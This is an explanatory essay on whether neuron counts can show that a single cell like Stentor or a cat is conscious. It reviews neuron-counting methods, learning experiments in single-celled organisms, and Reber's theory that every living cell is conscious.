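# Can counting neurons tell us whether a single cell or a cat is conscious?

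## The question and three claims about neuron counts

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism that lives in ponds. It has no neurons, the cells that carry signals through brains and nerves, while a cat has more than a billion. Many people conclude from these facts that the cat is conscious and *Stentor* is not. Most scientists who study the subject would accept both conclusions. It is less clear that the number of neurons is a good reason for them, because inferring consciousness from a neuron count takes assumptions that people seldom state.

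Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, took up the question for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know how much to value grants for animals such as chickens and fish. Muehlhauser wrote that if a fish is not conscious, whether its preferences are met may matter no more than whether a chess-playing computer wins its games, but if it is conscious, its pleasure and pain probably matter for the same reason that other people's do.

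### Consciousness, sentience and cognition

In this debate, a creature is conscious if it has experiences, such as seeing a colour or feeling the cold, so that there is something it is like to be that creature. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from more demanding abilities such as recognising oneself in a mirror or remembering one's past. A creature could feel pain without having any of those abilities.

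Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, especially good or bad ones such as pleasure and pain. The word overlaps with consciousness, and some writers define it more broadly. *Cell consciousness* (Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues, 2024), for example, includes plain sensory experience, such as seeing a sunset.

Cognition, broadly defined, is taking in, storing and using information to act. This could happen without any experience, as swimming bacteria illustrate. A bacterium senses the chemicals around it and keeps a brief chemical trace of what it sensed a moment earlier. If conditions are improving, it tends to keep going; if they are getting worse, it is more likely to change direction. This is how it finds food, and it counts as cognition under the broad definition. Yet Robinson and colleagues point out that a few molecular reactions account for the whole process, and that a fairly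 simple system of differential equations describes them. They conclude that this leaves no place for consciousness. That goes a little far, since one can also write equations for the firing of a human neuron. But the example does show that we can't directly infer that something feels from the fact that it remembers and decides.

### What a neuron is and how to count neurons

A neuron is a cell specialised to receive signals from many other cells and pass on electrical and chemical signals quickly. Brains also contain glia, which support the neurons. Roughly half of all cells in the human brain are not neurons, so anyone counting neurons has to tell them apart from other cells.

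Weighing a brain is no substitute for counting its neurons. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, gives the example of the sea hare, a giant sea slug that can weigh more than 12 pounds. Its brain is much larger than a whole fruit fly but has only 18,000 neurons, while the fly's has 100,000 or more.

For a long time researchers sliced brains thinly, counted the cells in some of the slices and extrapolated. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator, which turns the brain into a soup. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, used it on eight species, the cat among them. They cut each brain in half, separated its main parts and ground each part in detergent until no visible particles remained. The detergent destroys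 the outer membranes of the cells and leaves their nuclei, the compartments that hold the DNA, floating in the liquid. The team added a dye that makes DNA glow, shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, placed small samples under a microscope and counted. Finally they applied an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein present in the nuclei of most neurons and absent from glia, and noted what share of at least 500 nuclei carried it. The total follows by multiplication:

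neurons = nuclei per unit of volume × total volume × share of nuclei with the marker

As an invented example, suppose the soup fills 100 millilitres and samples of 100 nanolitres contain 100 nuclei on average. The soup then contains 100 million nuclei, and if a quarter of them carry the marker, the tissue had 25 million neurons.

The method assumes that every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* states. It also assumes that the marker identifies the neurons. A few types lack it, but Jardim-Messeder and colleagues judge them too rare to affect the totals. The one-nucleus assumption is safe for cats but not for all animals. According to the review *Arthropod spatial cognition*, one tiny wasp has only 215 brain neurons with a nucleus, so counting nuclei would miss the rest.

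Neuron counts are much more reliable for some species than for others. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the easy case because its nervous system has 302 neurons, in much the same positions from one worm to the next (*Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*).

There are two good counts for the fruit fly, and they differ. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues reconstructed the neurons of one adult female from electron microscope images and counted 139,255 (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). Raji and Potter dissolved brains into a suspension of cell nuclei, counted the neuronal nuclei in samples of it, and got an average of 199,380 neurons per brain, which is 43 per cent more (*The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, 2021).

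The standard honeybee figure is much older. Witthöft (1967), in *Absolute Anzahl und Verteilung der Zellen im Hirn der Honigbiene*, sliced the brain of a worker bee, traced the nuclei in one half onto paper, counted them and doubled the result. This gave 851,458 cells, plus or minus 15 per cent. Glia make up a little over 5 per cent, which leaves about 810,000 neurons. The often-quoted "almost a million" has another origin. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* lists 960,000 and cites a 2001 paper by Menzel and Giurfa.

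The estimate of 1.2 billion neurons in a cat's brain comes from doubling the count for half of one cat's brain. Writers who say cats have "hundreds of millions" of neurons are counting only the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

Even the famous figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain, because it is the average of only four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, uses their standard deviation of 8.1 billion to calculate a margin of error of 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the data support an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the true value. Goriely finds no clear explanation for the gap. Brain weight does not obviously explain it, since the lightest of the five women's brains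 had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest had 63 billion.

Humans do not have the most brain neurons of any animal. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant.

| Creature | Neurons | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| *Stentor* | 0 | It is a single cell |
| *C. elegans* (worm) | 302, in the whole nervous system | Complete count of individual neurons |
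| Fruit fly | 139,255 or about 199,000 | Reconstruction by Dorkenwald and colleagues; soup count by Raji and Potter |
| Honeybee (worker) | about 810,000 | Witthöft, after subtracting glia |
| Cat | about 1.2 billion | Jardim-Messeder and colleagues, one animal |
| Human | about 86 billion; average could be 61 to 99 billion | Goriely, from two studies |
| African elephant | 257 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |

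These errors hardly affect the order of the list, since a human has nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm. But they would matter for setting a threshold for consciousness. If the threshold were 150,000 neurons, a fruit fly would qualify as conscious by one method of counting and not by the other.

### Three claims

People who argue from neuron counts may have any of the following in mind.

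- The necessity claim: nothing without neurons is conscious.
- The threshold claim: consciousness begins at some minimum number of neurons, or at some minimum degree of brain complexity.
- The scale claim: more neurons mean more consciousness, or more intense experience.

A person can accept the necessity claim and reject the other two. Suppose that consciousness requires neurons and that any working network of them, however small, produces experience. Then the single-celled *Stentor* is not conscious, the worm with its 302 neurons is, and there is no further minimum to look for. It also doesn't follow that a cat's hunger is stronger than a worm's. The necessity claim rules out consciousness only in creatures without neurons and leaves open how the others compare.

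The threshold claim doesn't imply the scale claim either. Once a brain is large enough for experience, additional neurons might add skill without changing feeling. Stolte reports that a small insect may have one or a few neurons for a function where humans have thousands, and that the extra neurons make performance more precise. They need not make pain more intense. The scale claim also doesn't depend on the necessity claim. Someone who thinks every living cell is conscious, as the psychologist Arthur Reber does, could still believe that a billion neurons working together have far richer experience than a single cell.

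Only one of the claims can follow from another. If the threshold is a number of neurons, the necessity claim follows, because zero is below any minimum. It does not follow if the threshold is a degree of complexity that something other than neurons could reach. Functionalists have reason to allow that possibility, because they hold that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. Muehlhauser assumes functionalism in his report.

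Using neuron counts to justify the everyday view that a cat is conscious requires a stronger claim than necessity, that having enough neurons is sufficient for consciousness. Few people would accept this without qualification. The human gut has its own large nervous system, which Muehlhauser notes would keep coordinating digestion even if its main connection to the brain were cut. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the gut has its own experiences.

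The scale claim has similar trouble if taken literally. It implies that an elephant is about three times as conscious as a human, although 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain. Witthöft's drone (a male honeybee) had 1.2 million brain cells, 42 per cent more than the worker, but the extra cells were all in the parts that process vision. Without those parts, the worker had nearly 30,000 more cells than the drone. In the solitary bee *Centris pallida*, by contrast, females have more brain cells. *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* (Barrett and Godfrey, 2026) reports 1.44 million in females and 0.89 million in males. It would be odd to infer from this that female *Centris* bees have 60 per cent more experience. A defender of the scale claim can reasonably reply that only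 certain neurons count, but would then need to explain which ones and why.

### Why no measurement decides the matter

Nobody can observe another creature's experience directly. Each of us is certain only of our own, and we infer that others have experiences from how similar they are to us. Other people have similar bodies, behave in similar ways and describe their experiences in words, so the inference that they are conscious is about as strong as such inferences get. A cat shares much of our anatomy and reacts to injury much as we do. A bee is less like us, and the single-celled *Stentor* has little in common with us beyond what all complex cells share.

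In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) describe getting objective data about phenomena that appear "intrinsically subjective and private" as one of the field's main difficulties. They still consider a test that could determine whether an infant, an unresponsive patient or an animal is conscious to be a goal. Muehlhauser wrote that, apart from what humans report about themselves, we barely know which kinds of evidence are relevant, and he called his own probabilities that different animals are conscious "made-up".

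Neuron counts face the same difficulty. Ideally, we would compare the counts of creatures known to be conscious with those of creatures known not to be. But only humans can report their experiences, and the nine human brains that Goriely discusses all had between 62 and 95 billion neurons. That sample gives no evidence about whether a creature with one billion neurons, or 302, is conscious.

Filling the gap requires a theory of what neurons do that matters for experience, and different theories use the same neuron count differently. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Bernard Baars developed, information becomes conscious when it enters a central network that spreads it widely through the cortex. Neurons then matter because they form such a network, and a billion neurons arranged differently would not be enough. According to integrated information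 theory, consciousness depends on how far a system's parts act on one another as a whole. Robinson and colleagues note that this grants some consciousness even to simple nonliving systems, in which case having no neurons would not rule out consciousness in *Stentor*. There is no quick way to choose among the theories. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite one review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found that only 15 per cent of experiments on theories of consciousness ended up challenging a theory.

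Robinson and colleagues propose identifying the functional and anatomical markers of basic experience in people, then looking for them in other organisms. Reber objects that humans, having the most sophisticated kind of consciousness, are a poor guide to its simplest form. Robinson and colleagues concede that this has some force, but answer that humans also have the basic kind, and that without human experience we would have no basis for defining sentience. They seem right about the definition, but their method is more vulnerable. An anatomical marker found in human brains will be a feature of brains, so researchers will not find it in a creature without a brain, whether or not that creature feels anything. Functional markers are less prone to this problem, provided they do not also presuppose a brain.

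According to Robinson and colleagues, most neuroscientists and experimental psychologists think that consciousness requires a nervous system and a brain of some minimum complexity, which animals perhaps first evolved about 500 million years ago. On this view all vertebrates are conscious, and so are arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and cephalopods such as octopuses. Muehlhauser thought that mammals, birds and fishes were more likely than not to be conscious, but that insects were unlikely to be. The majority view combines the necessity claim with a threshold in complexity, but Robinson and colleagues don't put a number on that threshold. If every arthropod is conscious, a threshold measured in neurons would have to be below 10,000, because the fairy wasp has fewer than that in its brain. Stolte describes this wasp as able to fly, mate and find a host for its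 eggs.

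## What a single cell can do: learning in Stentor and Paramecium

*Stentor* has no neurons, but it changes its behaviour in response to past events, an ability people usually attribute to brains. Biologists have argued for more than a century about whether such changes in single cells count as learning. Most of the debate has been about other possible explanations for them.

Gershman and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, define learning broadly as any lasting, adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience. "Experience" here means what has happened to the organism, whether or not it felt anything.

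The best-studied species, *Stentor coeruleus*, is a trumpet-shaped cell about a millimetre long, big enough to see with the naked eye. Its narrow end anchors it to a surface, and beating hairs (cilia) around the wide end draw in water and food. When something jolts the cell, it contracts into a ball within a few milliseconds and then needs 45 seconds to a minute to stretch out again. Contracting helps protect it from predators, but it can't feed while contracted, and a jolt may only be harmless turbulence. The cell therefore does best if it contracts at first and stops once the jolts have turned out to be harmless.

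### Escalating avoidance

In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how a related species, *Stentor roeseli*, responds to repeated irritation. At first it doesn't react, then it bends away, alters the beating of its cilia, contracts, and finally lets go of its anchor. Because the response changed while the irritation stayed the same, Jennings reasoned that something inside the cell must have changed. He also took care to rule out fatigue. This is fairly weak evidence of learning, since a cell could run through a fixed series of steps while keeping a record only of which step it had reached, though even that record is a kind of memory.

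Jennings's account fell out of favour, largely because Reynierse and Walsh reported in 1967 that they could not reproduce it, but they had tested the wrong species of *Stentor*. In 2019 Dexter and colleagues, from Jeremy Gunawardena's laboratory at Harvard Medical School, returned to Jennings's species, *S. roeseli*, and confirmed his main findings. The review *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* credits them with demonstrating a sequential logic in how the cell avoids irritation. Gershman and colleagues think that biologists were less critical of the 1967 failure because they expected it. Gunawardena is one of those colleagues, so this judgement is not independent, but the mistake about the species is clear.

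### Habituation and a second memory

Habituation is the easiest kind of learning to demonstrate. An organism habituates when it responds less and less to a repeated, harmless stimulus. Sensitisation is the opposite change, in which an organism responds more strongly to various stimuli after an unpleasant one (SaskOER, *Non-associative plasticity*). Neither requires the organism to link one event with another.

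Wood showed in 1969 that *Stentor coeruleus* habituates to taps. Habituated cells still contracted when tapped hard, so they were not exhausted from repeated contraction. Cells also habituated faster to weak taps than to strong ones, and their response declined with the number and pattern of taps, not with how often they had contracted.

Researchers have run a similar check on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei that can grow to a visible size. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, describes an experiment in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing quinine, which repels them, to reach food. Their aversion faded over five days, but they still avoided caffeine, and slime moulds that had got used to caffeine still avoided quinine. Fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity would have reduced both aversions.

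Wood also found that *Stentor* cells contract at taps again after a rest, but habituate faster than they did the first time. To study this effect, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, used an electromagnetic plunger to tap dishes of cells from below while a camera filmed from above. Each cell received 60 taps, rested, and then received 60 more. The taps came every one, two or three minutes and the rest lasted one, two, three or five hours, making 12 conditions. With 100 cells per condition, the team recorded 144,000 responses, each either a contraction or no contraction. Earlier studies had used a few dozen cells, but Ramdas and colleagues found that reliable measurements took several hundred, because a cell's response to any one tap is partly random.

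When cells were tapped once a minute, with an hour's rest between the two series, the typical cell's probability of contracting halved after about 11 taps in the first series. Cells varied widely, with 95 per cent needing between 3 and 27 taps. Each cell tended to switch rather abruptly from contracting to not contracting, and the group's average declined smoothly only because different cells switched at different times. In the second series the typical cell needed 36 per cent fewer taps, although some cells needed more.

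Spacing out the taps hardly changed how many taps a cell needed in the first series, but it slowed recovery:

| Time between taps | Taps needed to halve the response | Response after an hour's rest, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11.0 | 70% |
| 2 minutes | 11.8 | 47% |
| 3 minutes | 13.1 | 33% |

Because recovery was incomplete, the cells may only have seemed to learn faster in the second series. If they had not finished forgetting the first, their response would already have been partly reduced when the second began. One of the paper's reviewers had long suspected that earlier findings, including the reviewer's own, had this problem. Ramdas and colleagues addressed it by comparing how fast the response declined in each series when it was at the same level.

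Suppose the cell has a single memory, x, which changes with the taps, u, and which sets the probability of contracting, y:

dx/dt = f(x, u) and y = g(x, u)

The taps are identical in both series. If each value of y goes with only one value of x, y determines x, and therefore how fast x and y are changing. So the response should fall at the same speed whenever it passes through the same level. In an invented example, a cell's probability of contracting is falling by 3 percentage points per tap when it passes 60 per cent in the first series. If the probability recovers only to 60 per cent during the rest, it should fall by 3 points per tap at the start of the second series. If it falls by 6 points instead, something other than x must have changed.

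The speeds differed between the two series in all 12 conditions. Ramdas and colleagues infer that the cell has a second, slower memory. The two memories can be pictured as leaking tanks. Each tap adds water to the first tank, and the fuller it is, the less likely the cell is to contract. Some of this water runs into the second tank, which drains over hours. The more water the second tank holds, the faster the first one fills. After a rest, the first tank may be nearly empty, so the cell responds almost as it did at the start, but the water left in the second tank speeds up relearning. In support of this, the team found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how far a cell's response had recovered and how much faster it relearned, which is hard to explain if one memory controls both.

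The reviewer found the argument against incomplete recovery very strong, though it relies on smooth curves fitted separately to each series, and one of the 12 conditions gave an odd-looking curve. The duration of the second memory is less certain. The advantage shrank as the rest grew longer, but Ramdas and colleagues plan to make their claims about the memory's decay more tentative in the revised paper.

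### What the memory is made of

On the standard account, brains store what they learn by changing the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. *Stentor* has no synapses. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) looked for what it uses instead by giving cells cycloheximide and puromycin, two drugs that impair protein production. The cells habituated faster and stayed habituated for longer, although the researchers had expected the drugs to block learning, as they tend to in animals.

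This makes sense if the memory consists of something that has stopped working. In the model that Rajan and colleagues favour, *Stentor* senses taps through touch-sensitive receptor proteins spread over its surface, and habituates because these become inactive. It has to make new ones to respond again. A cell that can't make them stays habituated, and presumably also habituates sooner because fewer fresh receptors replace the inactive ones. Marshall, in *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, describes a model of this kind, in which processes that run at very different speeds account for a wide range of observations of *Stentor*. The second memory in the Harvard data might therefore be just another slow chemical process.

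The switch seems to involve calcium and phosphorylation, the attachment of phosphate groups to proteins, which changes how they work. Extra calcium in the water improved learning, while drugs that block the enzymes that add or remove phosphate impaired it. One of these drugs, KN-93, made habituation slower and weaker, as it does in animals. It blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that human neurons use to adjust their sensitivity to signals, but it also blocks some calcium channels, so the result doesn't show that CaMKII is responsible. According to the final abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, cells habituated faster when the team reduced the amount of one calcium-binding protein, so the relationship between calcium and learning is evidently not simple.

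Rajan and colleagues also found that habituation can survive cell division. Their university, UCSF, describes this as the cells passing on knowledge to their daughters. On the receptor model, it is plainer to say that the two daughters share the parent's surface, so each inherits some receptors that are already inactive. Marshall, the study's senior author, suggests that brain cells may have taken over this machinery from earlier cells that could learn on their own. That is possible, though a shared enzyme suggests a shared history without proving it.

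### Can a single cell associate two events?

Associative learning is harder because an organism has to learn that one event goes with another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a signal meant food. Many researchers have thought this requires a nervous system, and they have had good reason to be wary of claims that single cells can do it. In 1940, French reported that the single-celled *Paramecium* got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming down. But when Hinkle and Wood tested tube escape with *Stentor* in 1994, the cells swam down more often even if the exit was at the top, so they had not learned the way out.

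Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes a cleaner test from a 2026 preprint by Doan, Gershman, Gunawardena and colleagues. They gave *Stentor* a weak tap, which made few cells contract, and a strong tap one second later. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, which gave the cells time to stretch out again. After about ten pairs, the cells were contracting at the weak tap, before the strong one. This response faded with further pairs.

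We would expect the rise if the cells had learned that the weak tap signals the strong one. The fall could be habituation, since the strong tap also proved harmless. But sensitisation would also produce a rise. A series of strong taps might make a cell more responsive to any tap, whether or not a weak tap came before each strong one. Sensitisation could also fade with repetition, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the cells learned to associate the two taps.

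The deciding control would give other cells the same number of weak and strong taps, but at unrelated times. If those cells respond just as strongly to the weak tap, the pairing made no difference. Refractor doesn't mention such a control, and without one the result is suggestive at best. Gershman told Refractor that the team had no earlier evidence of associative learning in this organism, and that the evidence from other single cells was controversial.

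### Gelber's Paramecium

Much of that controversy concerns the psychologist Beatrice Gelber, who began training *Paramecium aurelia* as a graduate student at Indiana University. In an experiment published in 1952, she repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture for 15 seconds at a time, coating it on every third dip with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. After this training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained culture. In a second experiment, cells that met only a clean wire during training showed no such change, so familiarity with the wire did not explain the result.

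Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, argued in 1957 that the training had changed the water rather than the cells, because bacteria would have come off the wire and *Paramecium* would gather where the food was. Jensen did find many bacteria near the wire after training and few farther away. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Jensen replied that her stirring was too gentle to scatter them. In 1958 Katz and Deterline repeated her experiment and got the same result, but when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial, the effect disappeared.

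Most later reviewers attributed Gelber's results to the leftover bacteria and dismissed her work. Gershman told The Scientist that the criticism stuck "because it fit with people's predisposition" to assume that single cells could not learn. In the 2021 reassessment, Gershman and colleagues offer another explanation for the stirring result. Animals stop responding to a signal if food appears just as often without it. Stirring spreads bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer predicts food, and a *Paramecium* that had learned the association should lose it.

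This is possible, but it seems a little strained. Animal experiments usually break the link between signal and food over many trials, whereas Katz and Deterline stirred once. Jensen's explanation predicts the same result more simply, but it does not easily explain two of Gelber's other findings. Her cells did not approach the wire in the dark, where the smell of leftover bacteria should still have attracted them. They also remembered their training three hours later if she had spaced the trials out, but not if she had run them close together, even though close trials should leave at least as much food around the wire. Gershman and colleagues say that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning. That is probably too strong, but her work should not have been dismissed.

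In 1979 Hennessey and colleagues trained *Paramecium caudatum* with a vibration followed by an electric shock until the cells avoided the vibration alone. Cells that received vibrations and shocks at unrelated times did not learn to avoid the vibration. The *Stentor* result needs the same control. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* nevertheless objects that the *Paramecium* experiment did not rule out sensitisation. That looks too harsh, since unpaired shocks should have sensitised the cells about as much as paired ones.

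The amoeba results may be harder to explain without learning. Amoebae in an electric field normally move towards the cathode. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019) describes placing a food-related chemical at the opposite end, the anode. Afterwards amoebae moved towards the anode even when the chemical was absent, and they kept doing so for 44 minutes on average. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to three species. The biologist Ken Cheng, who was not involved, told The Transmitter, in *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, that this was probably the best evidence of learning in single cells, because the amoebae went against their natural tendency. Sensitisation would make a cell do more of what it already does, so it would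 not obviously make the cell reverse direction.

### From learning to experience

Learning does not need neurons. The evidence is strong for habituation and reasonable, though still disputed, for associative learning. This removes one argument that neurons are necessary for consciousness, which is that consciousness depends on learning and learning depends on neurons. Neurons could still be necessary for some other reason.

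Others draw a much bolder conclusion, that cells which learn must feel something. Jennings came close to it. *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* (Money, 2026) quotes his remark that if an amoeba were a large animal, we would credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger "on precisely the same basis as we attribute these things to the dog." People may well react that way. But we credit dogs with these feelings because of both their behaviour and their anatomy, which, like a cat's, resembles ours.

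To conclude that *Stentor* has experiences because it learns, one must assume that whatever learns has experiences. None of the experiments tests this assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. The two leaking tanks only illustrate the *Stentor* data, but if someone built them and connected them to a lever, the lever would respond less and less to repeated taps, recover after a rest, and then relearn faster. Hardly anyone would think that the tanks felt the taps. Gershman and colleagues also mention work on habituation in PC12 cells, a mammalian cell line grown in dishes. Anyone who accepts the assumption has to accept that these cells have experiences too.

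A defender could restrict the premise to living things, which would exclude the tanks. But the argument would then depend largely on being alive, and the defender would need to explain why life makes the difference. Arthur Reber's view that every living cell is conscious attempts to explain this. Or the defender could restrict the premise to a richer, open-ended kind of learning, as proponents of unlimited associative learning do. To qualify, *Stentor* would then need to do far more than contract at a weak tap.

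## The theory that every living cell is conscious

Arthur Reber's theory, the cellular basis of consciousness (CBC), in its present form holds that all living things, including bacteria, have experiences and that nothing else can, which rules out computers. If the theory is true, the necessity claim is false, and counting neurons could at most tell us what kind of consciousness a creature has.

Reber (2016), in *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind*, traces the idea to a caterpillar that was eating a basil plant. It seemed to choose where to bite and how much to tear off, and Reber came to suspect that it had a mind. The theory has grown since. In 2016 it covered organisms with flexible cell walls, sensitivity to their surroundings and the ability to move, which left out plants and fungi. Reber (2018), in *Sentient plants?*, was agnostic about plants. Reber, Miller and colleagues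 (2023), in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, count plants as conscious and credit every cell with self-awareness, as part of a case that Reber, Baluska and Miller, in *The Sentient Cell*, make at book length. They even hold that each cell in a body must "know that it knows" and know that other cells know. Robinson and colleagues reply that researchers have experimental evidence of that ability only in humans, apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows. The reply is a good one, but the central argument for the theory doesn't need this claim. It runs roughly as follows:

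1. Single cells sense, remember and decide, and they could not do so without awareness.
2. Nobody has shown what neurons have, and other cells lack, that could create experience.
3. If consciousness first appeared in some later animal, it appeared in a lineage that had none, which would be close to a miracle.
4. So consciousness began with the first cells, and all their descendants have inherited it.

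### How a bacterium finds food

Reber and colleagues call it "simply inconceivable" that a cluster of "dumb" gene-driven mechanisms could produce the abilities of single cells. But biologists have worked out almost molecule by molecule how bacteria navigate towards food, which is one of the main examples of these abilities.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, it moves in straight runs of about a second, with tumbles of about a tenth of a second in between that point it in a new direction. *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* sets out how it postpones the next tumble when conditions are improving:

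1. Receptor proteins in the cell's membrane bind food molecules outside. Inside the cell, the receptors connect to an enzyme, CheA.
2. CheA keeps attaching phosphate groups to itself and passing them to a messenger protein, CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate attached binds to the motors that turn the filaments and reverses them, so the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, then removes the phosphate, and the cell runs again.
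4. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, the cell tumbles less often, and it keeps going in a direction that has turned out well.
5. Meanwhile the enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. CheB works best when CheA has given it phosphate, so methyl groups build up while CheA is quiet. They make CheA more active again, and it returns to its usual rate.

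The methyl groups are the bacterium's memory. Their number lags a few seconds behind the food concentration, so the receptors in effect compare the present with the recent past. A stripped-down model needs only two equations, where a is CheA's activity, c is the food concentration on a suitable scale, and m is the number of methyl groups:

a = F(m − c) and dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

F is a function that rises as m − c rises, k sets how fast the memory changes, and a₀ is CheA's usual activity. In still water m drifts until a equals a₀, whatever the concentration, and the cell tumbles at its normal rate. If the cell swims into richer water, c rises at once and m follows slowly. Until m catches up, a stays below a₀ and the cell keeps running. The real system is sensitive enough to respond to a change of about one part in a thousand in how many receptors have food bound to them, according to *An Agent-Based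 Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

Woodruff (2016), in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, argues that the receptors, the messengers and the thirty or so genes that build the motor already explain how bacteria swim, without sentience. If sentience is real and has effects, Woodruff reasons, it should show up somewhere in this mechanism, and it doesn't. Robinson and colleagues add that an individual bacterium makes no choice, because its current state determines what it does, and that when two bacteria behave differently the cause is chance variation in their protein levels.

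But much of this, like their point about differential equations, is also true of brains. Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025), in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*, defend Reber's theory by pointing out that flexible behaviour in humans also traces back to chance differences between cells in their molecules and ion levels. Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, retells an older version of the point from the philosopher C. D. Broad. Broad imagined an archangel that knows all the chemistry of ammonia and everything about the nerves that carry its smell to the brain, and thought it still could not predict what ammonia smells like. If a complete mechanism that never mentions experience proved that there is no experience, a complete neuroscience would prove that humans feel nothing.

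The chemistry removes a reason for thinking that bacteria have experience, though it does not show that they lack it. Each of us knows from our own case that at least one brain comes with experience, and we keep that belief however well anyone explains the neurons. For bacteria, the only evidence was their behaviour, which can now be explained without awareness. Reber could reply that the chemistry simply is the experience, with no extra ingredient. That position is coherent, but the chemistry supports it no more than it supports its denial.

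Woodruff's other objection, about genes, is weaker. Hox genes shape the segments of the body in both fruit flies and humans, and Woodruff expected to find similar continuity if we had inherited sentience from bacteria. The navigation genes don't show it. But Nesin and Chandrankunnel list several kinds of ion channel, the pores that neurons use to signal, that originated in bacteria. These parts of our neurons are very old, but that doesn't show that experience is equally old, because they could have taken on new functions.

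Other examples of cellular intelligence have similar explanations. Some cells find their way through mazes, probably without planning ahead. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments by Tweedy and colleagues in which amoebae and human cancer cells did this by breaking down the attractant around them. This lowered the concentration nearby, and the cells followed the resulting gradient around corners.

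Reber also cites an experiment in which *E. coli* were given two sugars, lactose and soon afterwards maltose, and came to prepare for maltose as soon as lactose arrived. When the researchers reversed the order, the bacteria did not prepare for the second sugar, and Reber concludes that they had learned the pairing. Robinson and colleagues see no convincing evidence of associative learning in bacteria. They attribute this kind of anticipation to natural selection, which favours mutations that link responses to conditions that often occur together. Their explanation would also account for the effect working in only one order. Nesin and Chandrankunnel, though they side with Reber, describe a similar case, in which warmth switches on genes for living without oxygen, as a memory stored over generations.

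In another of Reber's cases, bacteria that had survived salty water coped better with salt up to two hours later, but their daughter cells did not. Reber calls what the survivors kept a "mental representation". But a chemical change that stayed in the mother cells would have the same effect.

Reber and colleagues also treat "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms, and see this as an advantage. But if the words are interchangeable, evidence of cognition, such as a bacterium's memory, automatically counts as evidence of consciousness, without any argument connecting the two.

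### What neurons might add

Reber and colleagues have a stronger case when they ask why neurons should matter. They write that most of their opponents simply proclaim that a nervous system is necessary. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, a 2025 paper on the ethics of reviving brains after death, ranks cellular consciousness as the most speculative of the alternatives it considers and treats a theory that depends on neurons as the most plausible. Even so, it calls the reply that a process is not conscious "because it does not involve a neuron" not entirely convincing.

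Norman Cook, Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and colleagues, in an open letter to the neuroscientist Christof Koch included in *Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and Others Debate Christof Koch*, propose that sentience begins with excitability, the ability of some cells to respond to a stimulus within milliseconds by letting positively charged ions rush in. They describe this influx as an alarm for the cell, because a torn membrane would also let ions in. The effect should be greatest in thin nerve fibres, where the influx changes the cell's ion content by about 10 per cent, compared with about one part in 100,000 in the squid's giant nerve fibre. On this view, higher awareness would come from billions of such cells acting in coordination.

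This proposal does not really answer Reber. Its signatories say the same mechanism operates in protozoa, and *Stentor* contracts within milliseconds. If excitability were enough for sentience, some single cells would be sentient but most would not, which would put the theory partway between Reber's and the usual one.

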